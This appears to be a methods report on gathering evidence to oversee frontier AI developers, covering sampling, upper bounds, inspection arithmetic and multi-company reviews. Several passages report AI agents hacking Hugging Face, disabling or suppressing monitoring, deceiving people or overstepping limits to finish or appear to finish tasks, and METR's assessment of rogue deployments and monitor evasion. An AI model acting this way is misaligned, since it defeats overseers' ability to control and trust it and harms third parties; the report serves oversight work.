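# Evidence-Gathering Methods for Overseeing Frontier AI Development

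## What overseers need to know, and about which population

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Overseers check whether the companies that build them, called *developers* here, train, test and use them safely. These overseers include regulators, attorneys general, government testing institutes, independent evaluators and the developers' own boards. They usually see only part of what goes on inside a developer. An evaluator may get access to a model for four working days, and an attorney general may get a count of failures that the developer itself compiled. Yet overseers have to reach much broader judgements, such as whether every model a developer has trained is safe, or whether everything its AI agents did last month was. How well limited evidence supports a broad judgement depends on how it was collected and on exactly what the judgement covers.

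In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through a task on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported that developers often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Developers then pledged to let outside assessors in, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI.

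### The parties

Which companies count as frontier developers depends on the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the frontier at one year behind the state of the art and includes companies that substantially extend a model somebody else trained. Under that rule, a company can drop out of the group if it stops improving its models.

Regulators apply rules written for AI, chiefly the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Attorneys general work mostly with older and broader law. California's case against OpenAI rests on unfair competition and public nuisance, and the attorney general's office had sent the company an investigative subpoena in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These offices can compel answers,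 but they may lack the staff to judge them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined that attack did so with OpenAI's consent.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes whose specialists test models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports, for example, that CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time.

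Independent evaluators are mostly nonprofits and small firms. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which takes no payment for its risk assessments but receives model access and usage credits from developers, according to its *Featured Research* page. Evaluators have little bargaining power. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with the Astra model but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026); under a voluntary standard in the field, independent evaluations are expected to often need 20 or more.

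Boards are part of the company and can act directly. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, can delay a release. Such powers may go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of that company's governance, can request an outside review of its risk report, but the commentator thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

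### What a development programme contains

A development programme begins with training runs, the long computations that set a model's internal parameters. Most people outside the company hear of a run only if it leads to a product. METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identified them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

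A developer may already be using a model it has not released. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of its own models in its research and operations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this differs from what customers get. Staff often use versions without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A model inside the company may also read private code, change experimental code or launch further training runs. Kwon and Casper use the term only for systems available solely inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also counts publicly available models if they do privileged work there. The wider definition suits an overseer better, because a publicly available model can do as much damage to the training code as an unreleased one.

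The safety procedures for runs and models include tests, monitoring of agents, limits on what agents can access, and rules about who signs off. Releases come last and are the part outsiders see. A product on the market generates user complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use generates no such signals, so outsiders learn about it only when the company tells them.

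SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what information about internal deployment those documents must contain. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as of January 2026 and found no independent way to verify the summaries under either SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

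Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold detail. METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and wrote a report of roughly 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. After reading both the public and private evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much its development was accelerating, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown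 calls*.

### Five populations and one sentence

A *population* is the set of all things a claim is about. In this field it is usually a set of developers, models, training runs, agent sessions or incidents. An *agent session* is one run of an AI agent on one task, from its first instruction to its end, together with the log it leaves. Models and incidents are hard to count. Developers adjust internal models continually, so it is often unclear where one model stops and the next begins. Incidents are counted only after somebody notices them, so nobody has a complete list.

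The claim "agents rarely break their limits" means that agents rarely do something their instructions or permissions rule out. In an invented example, a developer runs 12 million agent sessions and 100 training runs a year. Agents break their limits in 2,400 of those sessions, and 2,000 of the 2,400 are security tests, in which the developer asks a model to attack a practice target.

| Population | Units in a year | Units with a breach | Share |
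|---|---|---|---|
| All agent sessions | 12,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.02% |
| Security-test sessions | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| All other sessions | 11,980,000 | 400 | about 0.003% |
| Training runs whose models went on to break a limit | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The sentence is true of sessions in general, where one in 5,000 goes wrong, but false of security tests, where one in ten does. It is also false of training runs, a fifth of which produced a model that broke a limit at some point. The developer could publish the top row and its critics the second, and both would be accurate.

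Counting incidents rather than sessions gives yet another figure. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, according to California's complaint, but people treat it as one incident. If 700 of the hypothetical developer's 2,400 sessions belonged to a single joint operation and the rest were separate, the year had 1,701 incidents. That count can't be converted to a percentage, because there is no total of "possible incidents" to divide by.

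The right population depends on the decision. A board that wants to know whether its test environment is secure should look at the security tests. A regulator worried about harm to other companies probably cares most about the yearly total, which can rise even as the rate per session falls if the developer runs more sessions.

### Five kinds of claim

The population determines what a claim is about. Claims also differ in kind, and each kind needs its own evidence. California's allegations against OpenAI include a figure that helps distinguish these kinds. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than the company had published or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that the company itself reported these cases. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

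An *existence claim* states that something has happened at least once. One well-documented case is enough to prove it, and if the admission is accurate, there are many cases of loss of control during testing. Failing to find a case is only weak evidence that none exists, since the searcher may have looked in the wrong place.

A *prevalence claim* states how common something is in a population, which is the number of cases *K* divided by the population size *N*. The published accounts of the complaint give a *K* of more than 80 but no *N*. Eighty cases would be one in 150,000 of the hypothetical developer's 12,000,000 sessions a year, but one in 125 of 10,000 security tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which rate is closer to the truth, or whether both are far off.

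A *bound* is a weaker claim: a limit on how common something could be, given what somebody examined and found. The 80 cases are a lower bound, because others may have gone unnoticed. Upper bounds take more work. Suppose the hypothetical developer reads 600,000 of a month's 1,000,000 session logs and finds all 50 breaches in them. Without further assumptions, it can conclude only that the month had between 50 and 400,050 breaches, since every unread session might contain one. Choosing at random which logs to read narrows that range enormously.

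A *trend claim* concerns change over time, and it holds only if the measure and the population stay the same. If the hypothetical developer logs 100 breaches in March and 200 in April, its agents may have got worse, or it may have run twice as many sessions or installed a better monitor. The choice of models can also change the measured trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated its models had recently progressed at 1.7 times their earlier rate, while METR estimated 1.9. According to the article, METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its own data.

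The most ambitious kind of claim is the *causal claim*, about why something happened. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, made one when he blamed the July attack on OpenAI's culture, which he says puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. This reply is about a different population, all major developers, but it bears on the cause. If companies with different cultures have the same failures at similar rates, OpenAI's culture explains less of what happened in July. But nobody has published comparable rates, and the companies may share the culture that Bonta objects to. A causal claim depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which a single incident seldom provides.

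### Choosing what to examine

A *census* examines every unit in the population. This is feasible for the hypothetical developer's training runs, which number about two a week. Human readers could not examine all of its agent sessions, so someone has to choose which ones they read. At five minutes a log, one month's sessions would take more than 83,000 hours, or about 40 working years.

In a *probability sample*, every unit has a known, non-zero chance of selection. If an assessor randomly draws 1,000 of a month's 1,000,000 sessions, each session has a one in a thousand chance of being selected. The chances can be unequal, for example higher for security tests than for routine coding, as long as the assessor knows them and corrects for them afterwards. Because selection is random, the assessor can calculate how much the sample is likely to differ from the full set of sessions.

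In a *purposive sample*, researchers use their judgement to choose cases they can learn from. METR's roughly 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff are an example. The people who know the most about a training programme are the right ones to explain how it works, but their answers are a poor guide to what share of all staff would agree with them.

Either way, the assessor needs a list to choose from, called the *sampling frame*. *Coverage* is the share of the population that the frame (or a monitoring system) reaches. Suppose the hypothetical developer's log store holds 900,000 of the month's 1,000,000 sessions, so coverage is 90 per cent. A lottery over the store can't select the other 100,000 sessions, so it yields a probability sample of the store only. That does little harm if the gaps are accidental, but they may not be. According to California's complaint, as summarised in Associated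 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If 150 of the month's 200 breaches are in the missing sessions, an assessor who reads the whole store without error will still find only one breach per 18,000 sessions, when the true rate is one per 5,000.

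Regulators face the same difficulty. New York requires developers to register, which gives the state a list of companies to choose from, while Kwon and Casper found no such mechanism in California's law. Neither state has a list of the models or agent sessions inside those companies, so regulators have to sample from whatever list the developer provides.

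## How a sample supports a statement about the whole

The hypothetical developer that found 50 breaches in 600,000 of a month's 1,000,000 session logs could not rule out another 400,000 breaches in the remaining logs. But if the 600,000 logs were picked at random, the month's total is very probably between about 70 and 100. If the month had 200 breaches, a random 60% of the logs would contain about 120 of them on average, and almost never as few as 50.

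### No cases in the sample

Most outside assessors can read far fewer logs than that. Suppose an assessor draws 300 sessions at random, reads them all and finds no breach. The true rate may still be above zero. If 1% of all sessions contained a breach, each draw would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean draws would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. At higher rates, that chance would be smaller. The assessor can therefore rule out rates above 1%. This limit is called the *95% upper bound* because the method wrongly rules out the true rate at most 5% of the time.

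In general, when *n* random draws turn up no cases, the bound is the rate *p* at which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. This is close to 3/*n*, an approximation doctors call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for series of more than 30 patients. They were writing for surgeons who had taken up keyhole operations and were reporting no deaths, or even no complications.

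The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 1%. A clean result on all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public test set, would lower the bound to 0.57%.

Tighter bounds require many more clean logs. To show that breaches are no more common than one in 5,000 sessions, an assessor would need 15,000 clean logs, or about 1,250 hours of reading. A bound of one in a million would take three million logs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this kind of bound to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983, and repeats a warning from later work that very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate. A rate that looks small in a test can also mean many failures in use, because users often send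 a model orders of magnitude more queries than its testers did (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). The 300 clean sessions are compatible with as many as 10,000 breaches in a month of a million sessions.

How much an overseer learns from a clean result also depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur compares two models, one of which gives harmful answers twice as often as the other. If the worse model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, it is only about 7% as likely as the better one to get through all 520 prompts cleanly, so a clean result is good evidence that the tested model is the better one. If the worse model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts, the figure is 77%, and a clean result does little to tell them apart.

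The 95% is a convention. The 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 2.3 for 90%, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for any level. According to the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), plant-health inspectors commonly use 99% for plants that growers will put in the ground, but 80 to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. Presumably this is because a pest does more damage on a plant that goes on living. The bound stays above zero at any confidence level below 100%, so sampling "can never prove that a pest is truly absent", as NAPPO puts it.

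People easily mistake an upper bound for an estimate. A board that multiplied 1% by 12 million sessions and planned for 120,000 breaches a year would be assuming the highest rate consistent with the sample. Drug regulators have this problem too. Their guidance favours the rule of three for side effects that no trial picked up, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make such side effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that deliberately cautious bounds can cause problems in later calculations, so analysts should build what they already know into the estimate. But outsiders know little about a new AI model in advance, and the developer holds most of the information. An overseer is probably better off starting from the bound, provided nobody treats it as a forecast.

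### A few cases in the sample

When an assessor does find cases, the *exact binomial interval* replaces the rule of three. If the true rate were at the interval's lower end, the chance of finding that many cases or more would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper end, the chance of finding that many or fewer would be 2.5%. The more familiar method, which puts a margin of error on either side of the observed rate, is unreliable when there are few cases. When there are none, the calculated margin is zero, and *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the method can't be used.

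In *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, human raters judged 360 safety cases and found 13 in which a model fell below a minimum safety standard. That is a rate of 3.6%, with an exact interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. For Claude alone, they found 3 failures in 90 cases. The rate is similar, at 3.3%, but the interval is about twice as wide, from 0.7% to 9.4%, because there are only a quarter as many cases.

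Comparisons between small samples are weaker still. In the same study, models failed in 6 of 72 cases with one set of instructions and in 1 of 72 without it. This sixfold gap could be due to chance, because the interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, which includes zero.

### Missed cases and near-copies

The calculation for the 300 clean sessions assumed that the assessor would have recognised every breach. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a reviewer or an automated monitor detects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same question about medical trials that report no harm, namely how thoroughly anyone looked for it. If the assessor's sensitivity is only 60%, reading 300 logs provides as much evidence as reading 180 perfectly, and the bound becomes 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%.

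Measuring the sensitivity takes a separate test, because a reader who found nothing can't tell from the same logs how much they missed. One such test is to plant known breaches among the logs and count how many the reader catches. If a monitor also flags harmless sessions, the estimate needs a further correction.

The calculation also assumed 300 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose the assessor instead drew 30 tasks at random and read 10 sessions of each. Agents that attempt the same task with the same tools tend to succeed or fail together, so the tenth session adds less than the first did. Statisticians measure the likeness with a correlation, *ρ*. It is 0 when sessions on one task are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they all turn out the same way. With *m* sessions in each group, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by the *design effect*:

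$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

For *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 300 sessions count as about 81 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.7%. If the sensitivity is also 0.6, the 300 clean logs rule out only rates above 3/(81 × 0.6), or about 6%, which is six times the original bound.

AI tests often run each task several times. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 published runs of a telecom customer-service test, four for each of its 114 tasks. If all 456 had been clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.66% for independent runs, but 2.6% if the four attempts at a task always went the same way. In fact, the test's own scoring failed 231 runs, and other checks raised the number flagged to 407. Huang does not count the remaining 49 as evidence of compliance, because each check covers only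 some kinds of failure. In this report's terms, the checks' combined sensitivity is unknown.

An assessor can't estimate *ρ* from a sample without cases either, because nothing in it varies. The assessor has to use earlier data or a cautious guess. The formula is also only approximate when cases are very rare. Pests tend to cluster in a few boxes, so plant inspectors use a separate distribution for clustered cases, the beta-binomial. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling* covers it alongside the simpler methods.

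### Small populations

The rule of three works when the population is much larger than the sample. The hypothetical developer has only 100 training runs a year. Suppose 5 of them break a safety rule and an inspector examines 20, drawn at random. The first draw misses the five with a chance of 95/100, the second with 94/99, the third with 93/98, and so on, because each inspected run leaves the pool. After 20 draws the chance of having missed all five is about 32%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 68%. This is the *hypergeometric* calculation. For *n* inspections among *N* runs, *D* of which break the rule, the chance of a catch is

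$$1 - \binom{N-D}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

If the inspector recognises only 60% of the breaches in the runs they examine, the chance of catching at least one falls from 68% to about 48%. Even if they can recognise every breach in those runs and find none, up to 12 of the 100 runs could still contain breaches, at 95% confidence.

*SciCheck* (2026) tested similar arithmetic on forged records of training runs. A verifier recomputed ten randomly chosen segments of each run and compared them with the record. When a tenth of the record was forged, at most 35% of the forged runs should have passed by this calculation, and between 31% and 49% did. When half was forged, none passed. For one type of model, 22 of 45 lightly forged runs passed. In 21 of those 22, all ten segments drawn were genuine, so the forgery was missed because the verifier drew too few segments, not because the comparison failed.

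### How nuclear inspectors set sample sizes

Nuclear inspectors work backwards from the theft they want to catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It starts from a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount with which somebody might be able to make a bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. Dividing it by the amount in each container gives *D*, the number of containers a thief would have to empty. The inspectors then choose *β*, the chance they accept of missing the theft, and calculate how many of the *N* containers to check:

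$$n = N\,(1 - \beta^{1/D})$$

This approximates the hypergeometric calculation. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the approximate sample size exceeds the exact one by at most three containers in any case that matters for safeguards.

The agency's technical manual, IAEA (1982), gives two examples with *β* at 5%. In the first, a store holds 12,000 containers with about 20 kilograms of uranium each. A thief must empty 75 of them to take 1,500 kilograms, and inspectors need to check 470. In the second, a store holds 360 containers of a powder with 0.375 kilograms of plutonium each. A thief must empty about 21 to take 8 kilograms, and inspectors need to check 48. Inspectors check 4% of the containers in the first store and 13% in the second because the share depends only on *β* and the number of containers emptied, *D*, and it rises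 as *D* falls.

Applied to the hypothetical developer's 100 training runs, the formula gives the last column of this table.

| Runs that break the rule | Chance that 20 inspections catch at least one | Inspections for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90 |
| 5 | 68% | 37 |
| 10 | 90% | 21 |

Setting the significant quantity is the hard part for AI. The IAEA can base a rough threshold on physics, but an AI regulator has to decide how many rule-breaking runs are too many. If even one is too many, the regulator might as well inspect every run.

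*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI chips. Under its proposal, inspectors look for saved traces of a forbidden training run, and a trace on a single chip is enough to prove the violation. To catch a run of a given size with 90% probability, they need to check a roughly fixed fraction of the chips a company owns. The fraction is smaller for larger runs because they leave traces on more chips.

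Sampling can still catch a thief who takes a little from each of several groups of containers. The IAEA manual gives an example in which 600 kilograms disappear from each of two groups and smaller amounts from three others. Each of the two larger thefts has about a 30% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance that all five go unnoticed is only 4.4%. The same should hold for a developer that spreads rule-breaking runs over several teams, as long as the inspector samples every team using the formula.

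In practice the agency often accepts less than a 95% chance of detection. According to the IAEA glossary, the common levels are 20%, 50% and 90%, and the real chance can be lower because inspectors must also recognise a tampered container once they have picked it. The formula also assumes that all the containers in a group hold the same amount. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* drops that assumption and models a thief who empties as few containers as possible. If some are fuller than others, the thief can empty fewer of them, which leaves inspectors fewer tampered containers to find. Training runs differ far more than containers do. One run on a developer's largest cluster may matter more than 50 small experiments, so it makes sense to inspect all the largest runs and randomly sample only the rest.

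### Missing answers

The calculations so far assume that the assessor sees every unit they draw, but developers can decline to answer. Suppose a regulator asks all eight developers in a market whether they monitor their internal agents. Four reply, and all four say yes. Without further assumptions, the regulator can conclude only that the true share is between 50%, if none of the other four monitors its agents, and 100%, if all of them do.

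These are *worst-case bounds*. The lower bound counts every missing answer as a no, and the upper bound counts every one as a yes. If three of the four had said yes, the share would lie between 3/8 and 7/8. The width of the range always equals the share of missing answers. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents truthfully report that they haven't been burgled, burglary is at least rare. If only 10% have answered, and all of them say the same, up to 90% could be victims.

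The four developers chose to reply, and developers with good monitoring have more reason to reply than developers without it. Nobody outside can tell how strongly that affected who answered. If a lottery had picked the four, their four yeses would be strong evidence against a 50% share, because a random draw of four from an evenly split group would produce four yeses only once in 70 tries.

New facts about the non-respondents narrow the range. If published documents show that one of them monitors its agents and another does not, the share lies between 5/8 and 7/8. An attorney general with a subpoena can determine the exact share, if the answers are true. A regulator can instead make an assumption about the non-respondents, for instance that they resemble the respondents, but should disclose it because the conclusion then depends mostly on that assumption.

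### Why a larger sample does not cure a biased one

The IAEA glossary distinguishes two kinds of measurement error. Random error makes readings too high as often as too low, so it shrinks as inspectors repeat the measurement and average the results. Systematic error, such as that of a scale that always reads two kilograms too low, stays the same however often they repeat the measurement.

A sampling frame with gaps works like that scale. In the hypothetical developer's incomplete log store, the breach rate is about 0.006%, against 0.15% among the missing tenth of the sessions. A sample of the store will on average fall short of the true rate by

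missing share × (rate among the missing − rate in the store),

which is 0.1 × 0.144%, or about 0.014 percentage points. The true rate is 0.02%, so most of it has disappeared. The size of the sample does not appear in the formula at all.

A larger sample can even lead an assessor to a wrong conclusion. An assessor who reads 10,000 random logs from this store will most likely find no breach and report an upper bound of 0.03%, which is imprecise but correct. An assessor who reads 90,000 should find about five breaches and report a much narrower interval, from roughly 0.002% to 0.013%, that does not contain the true rate.

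Only better coverage helps when items are missing from the records being sampled. The IAEA learned this in the 1990s, when it emerged that some states had nuclear material and activities they had never declared. Its inspectors could not have found that material by checking more of the declared containers. The agency responded with a programme to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. An overseer of AI could look for missing sessions in a similar way, for example by comparing the log store with records the developer keeps for other purposes, such as its computing bills.

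### When there are fewer than a dozen developers

There are so few leading developers that an overseer can ask all of them. If all of them answer, there is no sampling error, and a margin of error on "6 of 8 developers" would be meaningless as a statement about those eight. In practice, some developers refuse, and the others give answers that do not measure the same thing.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows how much published safety results can differ in what they count. It looked for documents in which developers reported a rate at or near zero. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic's counted different tasks, with 30 attempts allowed at each. Google's Gemini report counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task's difficulty. The study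 took one claim from each developer, so it can't show how common such differences are.

Differences in the number of attempts allowed can reverse a ranking. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a dangerous task will succeed at least once in 23% of series of 5 attempts and in 79% of series of 30. If one developer allows 5 attempts and another allows 30, the second will look more than three times as dangerous on these figures alone, even if both tested the same model.

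Some published figures omit the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* notes that a reported 0% does not establish that there were no cases, because the developer may have rounded down. Even if there were none, the true rate could still be 14% if the developer made 20 attempts, or 0.15% if it made 2,000. A regulator can avoid much of this ambiguity by setting the tasks, the number of attempts and the counting rule before developers run their tests.

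## Reviews that compare several developers

Regulators can set their questions about safety practices in advance, just as they can set the rules for model tests. In a *portfolio review*, a reviewer asks several developers or programmes the same questions over the same period. Governments have reviewed their own large projects this way for more than 20 years. Reviews of AI companies follow similar steps, but most of the reviewers cannot require the companies to answer.

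### Government programmes as a model

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and has assessed the military's weapon programmes every year since 2003. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is the 24th edition and covers 104 of the Defense Department's most expensive programmes.

A weapon programme generally counts as major, and so qualifies for the review, if the department expects to spend more than $1 billion on research and development or more than $4.5 billion on buying the finished system, in 2024 prices. The auditors took a list of these programmes from the department's own database and searched budget documents for planned programmes that had not formally started. They left out classified programmes so that they could publish the report, and missile defence because it has no long-term cost and schedule plan to measure progress against.

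GAO sent a questionnaire to 72 programmes, mostly ones in development or early production. It tested new questions beforehand to make sure every office would read them the same way. It also collected budgets, schedules and risk assessments, interviewed officials, and compared the costs that some offices reported with the figures they had submitted for the president's budget. It did not check every answer; for example, it generally did not read the contracts to confirm basic details such as the contract type.

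GAO then scored programmes on a set of recommended practices. The marks show whether a programme has implemented a practice, started it, only documented it, or done none of these. Separate marks cover missing information and practices that do not apply. Scorers judge each programme's answers against the same definitions. The Space Development Agency, which is building a network of military satellites, said that it used a physical replica of a satellite on the ground instead of a *digital twin*, a virtual copy that changes as new data arrive. GAO gave it the lowest mark for digital twins because the replica does not process live data. The agency may have had good reasons for its choice, but the common definition lets readers compare its mark with those of other programmes.

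Programme offices reviewed drafts of their own assessments before publication. The auditors incorporated comments where they thought it appropriate, so an office could correct a mistake but had no veto. The audit took 15 months, from April 2025 to July 2026.

The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* backs GAO's requests for evidence by authorising the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, to obtain the agency records that an audit requires, if necessary by going to court. But auditors can't obtain a realistic delivery date if nobody has worked one out. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, and GAO expects the average to rise. Several programmes have delayed earlier milestones without moving the delivery date, or have yet to set a new one.

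The UK's National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA, 2026) reports each year on the Government Major Projects Portfolio. Which projects enter the portfolio is partly a matter of judgement. They typically join because they cost more than a department may spend without Treasury approval, because they are novel, complex or contentious, or because they need new primary legislation. In March 2026 the portfolio held 189 projects, including the HS2 railway and the Sizewell C nuclear power station, with a total lifetime cost of £924.2 billion.

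Each project submits data every quarter, including a red, amber or green rating for how likely it is to meet its objectives on time and within budget. The official responsible for the project normally supplies the rating, but NISTA publishes its own instead if it has supported or reviewed the project in the past six months. The totals therefore mix self-assessments with outside judgements. The head civil servant of each department approves the data before publication.

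Departments would find it hard to refuse, because NISTA works under a government mandate from 2012 and many of the projects need the Treasury's approval for their spending. Even so, 17 exempt projects have no published rating. NISTA lists 34 projects as red, or 18% of the portfolio. Under the worst-case method for missing answers, which would count every exempt project as red, the share would be 27%.

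### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Independent evaluators of AI companies have no comparable powers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used private evidence from several developers, but it depended on their consent. METR ran it as a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

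The findings apply to the *assessment window* of 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. The companies also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress.

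The evaluators then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts could be made public, and METR published the joint report on 19 May. Participants received a draft a week earlier but were not asked to approve it, and some of their comments led to minor corrections and additions. Under earlier arrangements, companies could review and approve certain evaluation reports before publication.

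Risk assessments usually cover a single model at the time of its public release. The pilot instead examined companies over a period of time, so it could include unreleased models, and METR can repeat it without waiting for a new release.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) groups its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess the agents' means, METR used information from the companies, six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

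The evidence on motive came partly from a collection of incidents. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. Their quality varied, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or evaded some of its monitors with modest effort. Monitoring an agent's reasoning looked more promising, because the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard problems.

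METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. An agent could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially over the following months.

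The evaluators needed evidence from only one company to show that agents at frontier companies could start a rogue deployment, but they needed evidence from every company to show that agents couldn't make one robust. Whether the second finding extends to developers outside the pilot depends on why the agents fell short. If they were poor at stealth and strategy, weaker models elsewhere presumably fall short too. But an agent's ability to hide also depends on how well the company investigates, so a company with worse monitoring could be at greater risk with a less capable model.

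METR describes what it gave up to get this access and says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any participant could leave silently at any point before it approved private information for publication. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four named took part and then left, perhaps because its results looked bad.

Participants could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note. METR was relatively reluctant to contest redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant,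 and tried to avoid prompting salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety.

METR stands by its conclusions despite all this. The omissions do little to undermine its finding that small rogue deployments were possible, because unflattering details would mostly have made the risk look larger. They probably matter more for its finding that agents could not make those deployments robust, since missing evidence from a single company could be enough to overturn it.

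Avoiding comparisons also removes much of the value of asking several companies the same questions. A regulator can learn from the public report that monitoring varied in quality, but needs to know which company has the weakest monitors. That information may well be in the private reports, but METR wrote those for the companies.

### Scores based on public documents

Reviewers who work mainly from public documents can include companies that refuse to cooperate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It selected them based on their position on the public AI model leaderboard Arena and their continued investment in frontier systems, and chose them to represent three continents. It kept the Chinese company DeepSeek even though none of DeepSeek's models were among the ten most capable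 at the time.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. They used company documents, news reports, outside research and published test results, and emailed each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, so experts could reasonably grade the same evidence differently. It averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores, using the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). It keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

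| Developer | Answered the survey | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | B- | C |
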